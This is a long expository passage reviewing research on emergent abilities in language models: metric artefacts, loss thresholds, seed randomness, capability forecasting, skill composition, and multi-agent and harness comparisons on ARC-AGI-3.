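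The researchers tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers marked each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, remove or change to reach the right answer, and performance improved steadily with model size.

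They also checked whether the flat part of the curve was really flat. A test of 100 questions cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With many more questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to study models they could not run. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the correct multiple-choice option above all the others. BIG-Bench scores many tasks in several ways, so this share is more informative than it would be if most tasks used those two rules. The jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probability it gave each option.

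Chance may also produce some apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the number at about a million). Among so many curves of score against model size, a few will look abrupt even if no ability changed abruptly.

The last test created jumps where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. The result was similar for networks that recognised handwritten characters when they were scored as correct only if they got several characters right in a row.

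The evidence from translation has the same weakness as the evidence from addition. Van Duijn and colleagues list translation from a few examples among the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. BLEU, a standard score for translations, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference translation and combines the results by multiplying them. A perfect three-word translation can therefore score zero, because it contains no run of four words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that a small rise in the error rate per token makes BLEU fall sharply, so a sudden rise in BLEU is weak evidence that the model's ability improved suddenly.

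This argument greatly weakens the case for sudden jumps in arithmetic ability as models grow, but it hardly affects the other meanings of emergence. A model's ability to add is just as undesigned if it improves gradually, and a fluid can have a simple description whether that description became accurate suddenly or gradually. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. His experiments did not test that, because they compared models of different sizes, not a whole with its parts. The paper makes the narrower claim that some reported jumps are mirages, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

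### When only complete success is useful

One reply is that the arithmetic is right but doesn't make the jump an illusion. Snell, Wallace and colleagues observe in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure people care about is often all or nothing. With a patch that is 95% correct, the calendar program may still crash on 29 February, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account.

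The effect becomes stronger as tasks get longer. An agent that has to get 100 steps right, with no chance to correct mistakes, succeeds 0.6% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Its users would see it go from useless to dependable while its error rate per step fell steadily. The objection about scoring therefore doesn't rule out a jump in usefulness with scale, even if no part of the model changed abruptly.

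The point at which an agent becomes useful may still be predictable, even if the change is sudden. Anyone who knew how the reliability of each step was improving could calculate roughly when the agent would start to succeed. A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have made this forecast in practice. They would have needed to choose the finer measure in advance, find that it followed a steady trend on that particular task, and know how it converts into complete answers.

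On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores were near chance. They recognised that a strict scoring rule could hide such progress, but they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. They also argued that long answers cannot fully explain the jumps, because some of them occur on multiple-choice tasks.

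On multiple-choice questions, whether the model chooses correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can give more and more probability to the right answer and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown faster. Snell and colleagues report that on MMLU and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge), the jump remained when they used a continuous measure based on probabilities.

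### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden jumps in ability in a set of models that were easier to compare. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a larger one that reached it sooner.

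On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), and scores climbed as it fell further.

To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability that a model gave to the right option began to rise at the same threshold, a loss of 2.2. The Brier score gives less clear evidence of a threshold, because it was already falling before the loss reached that point. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Du and colleagues reply that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better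 at the task.

A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model getting better at identifying correct answers. Suppose a model can't identify the correct option out of four and puts all its probability on one at random. It is right a quarter of the time, scoring 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, scoring 2, so its average is 1.5. If it learns only to spread its probability equally over the four options, its average halves to 0.75, but it still can't identify the correct one. The philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that a measure's relation to real mastery of the task matters, not only whether the measure is continuous.

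The results are better evidence for a threshold than for a sudden jump, because Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The continuous measures cover only the two multiple-choice exams. Part of the change at the threshold could come from models learning how to answer such questions at all, though scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tests that improved late are simply harder.

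If the bend is real, the part of Wei's definition about unpredictability still holds, even where the part about suddenness does not. Someone who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen MMLU performance stay flat at chance on two of the three measures, with no reason to expect it to rise at that point.

### Models of the same size that differ by luck

Nearly all these curves rest on one training run for each model size. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models that differed only in the seed for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

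In one experiment they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints marking each digit's position, which makes the task learnable. They trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. The share of models in the successful group increased with model size.

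The average score for a given size is then

average = q × (average of successes) + (1 − q) × (average of failures),

where q is the share of runs that succeed. If q rises from 40% to 60%, the average moves only moderately, but the most common result switches from failure to success. A researcher with a single run at each size will probably see the switch and report a jump. With other seeds, Zhao and colleagues obtained nearly straight lines from the same data and training settings.

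The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split. There was also an abrupt change that did not depend on luck in a single run. Models with fewer than three layers produced no highly successful runs, but such runs appeared as soon as models had three layers. The skill therefore seems to require a minimum model size, though this is smaller than the size at which most models learn it.

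Training hundreds of large models would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated the procedure with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the model with half a billion parameters fell into two groups, one scoring close to 0% and the other 25% or more. All the runs of a model three times as large scored around or above 25%.

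Random guessing on a test with four options would score about 25%. The two groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer with one of the permitted letters, and much less in what it knew about law or chemistry. The experiment is good evidence that whether a model learns a particular skill can depend on luck, though the skill here was a modest one.

A third experiment tested how models form questions in English. To turn "the dog that can swim does bark" into a question, you move the main verb's "does" to the front and leave "can" where it is. The training examples fit both this rule and a simpler one, moving the first auxiliary. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned either the correct rule or the simpler one and applied it consistently.

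*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that luck also affects when a skill appears during training. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved at many points in training, and compared ten models trained from different random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the model's input. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to do this. Some smaller models never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

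In the plotted training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule cannot have created this jump. The jump coincided with a change in which parts of the input the model uses. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, which appear at the same moment in several continuous measures.

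A leap during training is different from a scale jump, but it can produce one. If a skill arrives suddenly at a random time, and arrives earlier in larger models, then some small models will finish training before it arrives. Comparing finished models will then show the skill missing at one size and present at the next. Baherwani's and Zhao's experiments suggest that Wei's definition should say that the chance of acquiring an ability rises with scale, rather than that small models lack it and large ones have it. Nobody knows how far this applies to the largest models, since companies cannot afford to train them dozens of times with different seeds.

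### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues studied the hardest version of the forecasting problem, in which every model available so far scores at chance on a task. They tried to predict the pretraining loss at which a future model will start to do better, given only a few examples in its input.

Their method relies on fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned models on a task, those models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples, so the skill showed up in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further. They describe the score on a task by

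score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the chance level, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement starts. E depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C.

The researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and extend it back to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. This lets them predict where untuned models will begin to succeed. The method needs only saved versions from a single training run, because models of different sizes with the same loss behave alike.

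The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where they already knew when the jump began, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, using only models from before the jump. The predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump began, and often much closer. Some predictions worked using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the jump.

The method is useful, but it doesn't predict far ahead. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, an error of 0.1 in a loss of about 2 corresponds to nearly a threefold error in computation. Four times the computation is also a small step compared with the original examples. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a roughly 13-fold increase. The method also predicts only where improvement will start, not how good the model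 will eventually become.

Newer work has improved forecasts of loss more than forecasts of abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* shows that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow a scaling law if researchers tune their training settings thoroughly enough. The law had not fully appeared with 16 combinations of settings for each size, and became accurate only with 256. The researchers add that a model's abilities can still be hard to predict. Better-chosen scoring rules have removed some, but not all, of the irregularity in results on individual tasks.

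Zhao's results suggest that training can either succeed or fail at a given skill. If so, a forecast should include the probability of success as well as the score a successful model would reach, because a company that trains only one very large model could get either outcome.

Fine-tuning also gives early warning of a skill only if someone has already thought to test for it and has examples to train on. For example, a developer worried about attacks on software can fine-tune today's models on such attacks and estimate how soon later models will manage them without fine-tuning.

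## How narrow skills learned one at a time can produce sudden gains

Repairing the calendar program takes five narrower skills: understanding the complaint, finding the function that reads dates, knowing the rule for leap years, writing correct code and interpreting the test results. A model may learn these at quite different times, but it can't fix the bug until it has them all. Someone who tests only for finished repairs would therefore see a sudden new ability, even though separate tests of each skill would show the same model learning them one after another.

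### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though some single abilities jump. To explain how both can be true, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as adding one to the last number in a list. A model either has it or doesn't. Some of these skills help with far more predictions than others, and training picks up the most useful first. The last assumption is that usefulness falls off along the list as a power law:

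pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1),

where pₖ is the share of predictions that need the k-th skill.

Take α = 1, so that predictions need the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose also that each prediction needs only one skill, and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The avoidable loss that remains after n skills is then proportional to

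1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + … ≈ 1/n.

After a model has learned 10 skills, 5.8% of the avoidable loss remains, and after 100 skills, 0.6% remains. The 11th skill removes about 9% of the remaining loss, and the 101st removes about 1%. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the drops in loss soon become too small to see in the average.

The model also links the number of skills learned to scale. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a language model 100 times larger can hold 100 times as many skills. But if learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, 100 times the data yields only 10 times as many skills when α = 1, because a skill ten times further down the list appears a hundredth as often.

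In real text, the frequency of skills seems to fall much more slowly down the list. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.083 from the losses of the Pythia models. At that rate, learning ten times as many skills would remove only 17% of the avoidable loss. Learning one rare skill therefore barely changes the average loss, even if people care a great deal about that skill.

To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones among three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. As the networks grew, the average loss fell smoothly, while individual puzzles went from unsolved to solved at different network sizes. This shows that the explanation can work when researchers build separate skills into the data.

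The evidence from language is weaker. Across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, a few tokens became predictable at one size, but most improved at several sizes. Predicting most tokens may require many skills, or even individual skills may be learned gradually. Michaud and colleagues accept that the second is possible and say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

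They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients, reasoning that such tokens probably use the same machinery. In one group, the tokens all continued numbered sequences. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the predicted 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The result is consistent with the theory, but the test was loose, because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows exponents from 1.04 to 1.44. Learning ten times as many skills would remove 9% of the avoidable loss at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end.

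### When a task needs several skills at once

Suppose a task needs five skills, and a model has each of them with independent probability q. The chance that it has all five is q⁵, which is 0.03 when q is 0.5, 0.17 when q is 0.7 and 0.59 when q is 0.9. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the model nearly twenty times as likely to succeed at the whole task, even though each skill becomes less than twice as likely.

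Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for strict scoring, pⁿ, has the same shape, but p is the chance of getting one token right, whereas q is the chance that a model has a skill at all. Suppose the success rate is 3%. If failures come from slips on single tokens, each model succeeds in about 3 attempts out of 100 and has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If failures come from missing skills, about 3 models in 100 can do the task and the other 97 fail however often they try. Repeated attempts would therefore help to tell the two apart, as would testing the five skills separately. Zhao and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can split into successes and failures, which looks more like missing skills.

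The skills are probably not independent, though, because the general factor in test scores means that models strong in one skill tend to be strong in others. If the five skills always came together, the success rate at q = 0.5 would be 0.5 instead of 0.03, and there would be no sharp rise. Real skills probably fall between these extremes.

Some skills also depend on others. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in levels, where each level needs skills from the one below, and links two skills when the model can combine them. If the links are random, a well-known result about networks implies that the skills form only small separate clusters while the average skill has fewer than one link. Above an average of one link, a single large cluster appears, and at two it contains about 80% of the skills. A steady increase in links can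 therefore abruptly expand the range of possible combinations. A task that draws on several levels would improve more gradually, because its score averages over several such transitions.

### A theory of skill combinations, and a test

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use scaling laws to derive how much larger a model must be before it can combine skills. They assume that understanding a passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding. They also assume that errors on those questions closely track the avoidable loss. In the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves that loss.

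Suppose that a model fails on 10% of passages. Because the passages mix skills at random, most skills must have a fairly low failure rate. If the passages are joined in pairs, and a pair fails when either half does, about 20% of pairs fail. If a model ten times larger halves the failure rate on single passages, pairs fail about 10% of the time, as single passages did before. Most pairs of skills must then have a fairly low failure rate too. Another tenfold increase extends this result to sets of four skills, and another to sets of eight.

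A list of 10,000 skills contains more than 10²⁷ different sets of eight, and a training corpus of 10¹³ tokens can include only a tiny fraction of them. A model that could handle most of these sets would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen in training.

The theory does not predict a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", and a rough calculation supports them. For a 90% chance of success on a task that requires five independent skills, each skill must be about 98% reliable. Improving each skill from 90% to 98% means halving its error rate a little more than twice, which would take nearly 200 times the parameters and data under their scaling law.

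The proof is weakest where it joins passages. A joined passage may need one skill in its first half and another in its second, which is easier than using both at the same point. Arora and Goyal deliberately do not define what it means to combine skills. Their guarantee also applies only to text like the training data.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested combination directly. They picked k skills at random from a list of 101, and a topic from a list of 100, and models had to write a few sentences on the topic that used every skill. One request was for at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical argument. Counting the best of three attempts, these shares of the requests earned full marks:

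| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 scored 94% with two skills but 36% with five. If each skill had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have scored about 86% with five, so combining the skills was itself difficult. These scores are approximate because GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, and five human graders disagreed considerably with one another.

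Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the successful combinations were new. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. The share of combinations on which GPT-4 earned full marks fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six. The researchers calculated from the frequency of the skills and topics in a public corpus that the training text could contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. If so, more than a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must have been new. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they checked only for pairs.

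These models are old, but the test remains one of the better arguments that language models do more than repeat combinations from their training data. Training on examples can also improve a model's ability to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two small open models on texts that combined fewer than five skills, then tested them on combinations of five. Both earned full marks more than 15% of the time when the skills were ones the examples had covered, but only about 6% of the time when the skills were drawn from the whole list.

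### What changes inside a model when a skill arrives

In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters learned at random points in training to repeat a sequence, and larger models learned this earlier on average. The researchers traced this change to the models' attention heads.

An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information between token positions. At each position t, it gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and then adds up the information from them in proportion:

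output at t = Σ wₜₛ vₛ, summed over positions s up to t.

The weights wₜₛ add up to 1, and vₛ is the information that position s supplies. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern.

In the repetition task, the input lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model should continue with 9. Two kinds of attention head can do this together. The first gives most of its weight to the previous token, so the position of the original 9 carries the information that an 8 preceded it. The second, called an induction head, starts from the latest 8, gives most of its weight to the position that an 8 preceded, and copies the 9 there. The pair can continue any pattern in which B came right after A and A has now appeared again. Neither head is much use for this task alone, so it is a small example of a skill that appears only once a model has learned all the parts.

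To check that the attention patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took two saved versions of a model, one from just before the skill appeared and one from just after. They ran the earlier version on the same input but replaced its attention patterns with the later ones, leaving its other parameters alone. They first did this one head at a time to find the 16 heads with the largest effect. Replacing the patterns of those heads together recovered most of the missing performance, and replacing more of them had a stronger effect. The earlier version evidently had almost everything it needed for the skill except the right connections between positions.

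The replacement patterns came from the same input, so they gave the earlier model the position to copy from. The experiment is good evidence that the earlier model could already use this information, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the right position on a new input.

The researchers found similar jumps when models continued a numbered list, one of the skills that Michaud's gradient method had picked out, and when they chose the right name to end a sentence about two people. For more control, the researchers also used artificial tasks. In one, each digit of the output depended on three of 16 input digits. A small model learned the output digits in separate jumps, but it learned the whole task almost immediately when the researchers nudged it towards the right positions. In another task, models given longer inputs learned nothing in 10,000 training steps unless the researchers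 nudged them in the same way. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head gives the model a separate chance to find a useful pattern. That would explain why larger models tend to find the patterns sooner.

Even these jumps may hide gradual progress. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models slowly built up internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, which is hard to square with the idea that a skill is either present or absent. Baherwani and colleagues also found that models succeeded on different inputs for the same task at different times, so an average over many inputs would rise more gradually than their single-input curves. Their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary.

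### Whether reinforcement learning can join skills together

Reinforcement learning rewards finished work, so it might teach a model to combine skills it already has. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists and other ways of storing data. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at a given place in the list 1, 2, 3. A combined task might be to insert 4, delete the first number, insert 5 and report the final list. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single-step tasks and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps.

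Training on combined tasks improved performance on both combined tasks and single steps. Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps, but brought little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The difference was largest on a task that required the model to work through several branches and merge the results. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the separate steps, but as the problems grew longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task.

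He and colleagues offer a bound that explains part of this:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how well single-step training covers the situations that come up during the full task. C is at least the number of steps, so with 30 steps and a 1% error rate, the failure rate could reach 30% even with perfect coverage. If earlier steps lead to situations that were rare in training, C is larger and the bound is weaker.

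Mathematics gives a similar result. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of skills. Accuracy on each separate skill was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed both. The chance of success is therefore closer to c × q⁵, where c is the chance that a model with all five skills can also combine them. At q = 0.9, a c of 0.1 would cut the success rate from 59% to 6%. Part of the difficulty may be working out which skill to use at each step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found this to be crucial when models learn a combined task from examples in the prompt.

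Once a model has some practice in combining, reinforcement learning can extend it:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems made by joining two others, then tested them on problems made from three. Compared with training on the original problems, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 percentage points in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and to build solutions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered solutions that divided the work evenly before those that needed a long chain of steps.

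Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create this ability from nothing. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts if the model had already imitated two-part examples. Without those examples it produced no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, reinforcement learning in that experiment taught a model to nest one text operation inside another. Differences in difficulty might explain the conflicting results. A model that never solves a combined problem never earns a reward, so training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

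So far, practice in combining skills has mostly carried over to longer or rearranged versions of the same kind of problem. When He and colleagues tried their models on tasks that also needed unfamiliar skills, the gains were modest, but they found the same advantage for combined training in a small trial where models had to call several software tools for one request. If the practice carried over to every field, one round of it could improve many tasks at once, and narrow skills would add up to something much more general.

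None of these experiments involves the long tasks that leading models now do, such as repairing a large codebase over hundreds of steps. Some of those models' sudden gains may come from learning a last missing skill, or from combining old skills better, but nobody has demonstrated either. A test would need a list of the skills that one long task requires, a separate measure of each, and many saved versions of the same model. Researchers could then check whether the model starts to succeed at the whole task when it learns the last skill, or only some time later.

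## What models do when joined to tools and to each other

The skills a task needs can be spread across several models. One agent might interpret the complaint about 29 February, another search the code and a third run the tests, each passing its results to the next. If the three repair the calendar program and none could have repaired it alone, the ability is a property of the group. This kind of emergence is easy to claim on weak evidence, because three agents usually have more resources of every kind than one, and that difference could explain their success.

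### A test with equal resources

A fair test gives both sides the same means. Joining systems has produced something new if the joined system does what its best part cannot do with the same total computation, tools and information. As a formula,

gain from joining = S(whole; C, T, I) − S(best part; C, T, I),

where S is the score on a task, C is the total computation, T is the set of tools and I is the information available at the start.

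False gains from using several agents most often come from comparing systems that use unequal amounts of computation. Suppose an agent repairs a certain kind of bug in 30% of its attempts, and tests reliably show whether a repair works. Five agents working separately will then produce at least one working repair with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. One agent with five independent attempts would do equally well, because the five agents exchanged nothing.

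Tools can distort comparisons in the same way. If only one member of a team can search the web, comparing the team with a member that can't mostly measures the value of web search.

A model can also do better when another model gives it information. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a test by the agent-software vendor Agno on the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6, a stronger model. With the notes, it needed only a third as many output tokens per game. Agno concludes that agents learning from each other will beat the same agents working alone. The notes efficiently passed on what GPT-5.6 had learned, but the pair did no better than GPT-5.6 alone, which scored 100 when it had its own experience to draw on.

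Most studies that report gains from joining agents omit at least one of these controls. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that earlier comparisons gave the competing systems different prompts, tools or computational budgets. They cite Anthropic's figure that agents consume 15 times as many tokens. Many studies also used tasks that a model can answer in one go, such as writing a short program. On these, a vote among several agents cancels some of their errors, and five agents together reached 89% on HumanEval. In longer tasks, an early error changes the conditions for every later step, and a vote at the end may come too late to correct it.

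A single agent may fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, before it has used a team's budget. In that case, the team should be compared with a single agent that summarises its earlier work and continues. An equal-budget comparison also ignores time. Ten agents working in parallel may finish in an hour what would take one agent a day, which can justify using a team even if the single agent would produce the same result.

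### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A harness can't play a game without a model, so the useful comparison is between two harnesses running the same model. ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clear one. Its score depends on whether a player finishes and on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table rounds the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars.

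| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

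The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, this harness replaces the older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

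OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

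The remaining explanation for Astra's gain with the Provider Adapter is information from the model's own earlier work on the same game. More computation can't explain the gain, because the runs with the adapter were cheaper at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens across the games that both harnesses solved. The model also had no code interpreter or search engine, which ARC Prize leaves switched off by default.

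The effect of reasoning effort supports the same conclusion. It made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, where the model scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness probably went into recovering conclusions the model had already reached. The small differences within each column mean little because ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages.

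In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly calls this the like-for-like comparison, and the 55-point difference comes from the models. A harness with better memory raised Astra's score by 37 points to 99.9% but left the weaker model far from 100%, so the harness cannot supply the ability to work out an unfamiliar game.

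The fit between model and harness probably matters too. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as the conversation continues, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. A model trained to write everything important into its notes might lose much less. Because the effect of the harness depends on the model, performance can't be divided into a share due to each. Running several companies' models in each other's harnesses would show how much the fit matters.

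The two scores show how much ability a model can lose when the software around it discards its work. They do not demonstrate emergence from integration, because the model had more information in one condition than in the other. Which score to quote depends on the question. ARC Prize defended its standard settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It wants a common interface for comparing companies, and believes that a future AGI should succeed even under those conditions. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. Neither question can be answered from a score unless its harness is named, yet ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model and no harness.

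Other harnesses add tools as well as memory. One, called PRO-LONG, let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code interpreter.

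NVIDIA says its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the 30.16% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from a run in which the model had far less support. The AVO result shows that Opus 5 could take part in a system that solves the games, but not which component was responsible for the gain, or how Opus 5 would have done in a simpler harness with the same tools and budget.

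### When several agents do better than one

Kim and colleagues ran the controlled comparison for groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software repair and work in a computer terminal. Across 260 configurations they kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same, and varied the model and the arrangement of agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

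- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their outputs at the end.
- In a centralised group, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, the agents exchange messages directly.
- A hybrid group has a coordinating agent and direct messages as well.

The best result was on financial analysis, where a centralised group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. Decentralised groups scored 9.2% higher than a single agent at browsing the web. The worst result was on planning, where all four kinds of group scored at least 39% lower than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70.0% lower. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 40%, a group that did 80.8% better would score 72%, and one that did 70.0% worse would score 12%.

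The difference comes from how far a task can be divided. Agents can look up separate figures in a company's accounts with little information about each other's progress, but in planning, every step depends on the results of earlier steps. A single agent has the whole history in its context, whereas a group has to compress it into messages and use part of a fixed number of tokens to write and read them. Each agent also has fewer tokens for its own work, which Kim and colleagues think is why groups struggled on tasks that required many tools.

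By their measure, independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because mistakes passed unchecked into the final output. Centralised groups amplified them by a factor of 4.4, because the coordinating agent caught some mistakes before combining the results.

Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%. This is partly because a high score leaves less room to improve. An agent that scores 80% can improve by at most a quarter, while one that scores 20% can improve fivefold. But many groups scored below the single agent, so coordination itself can lower scores, and that loss is harder to make up when there is less left to gain. As models improve, a team that once helped with a task may start to lower performance on it, though it might still help with harder tasks.

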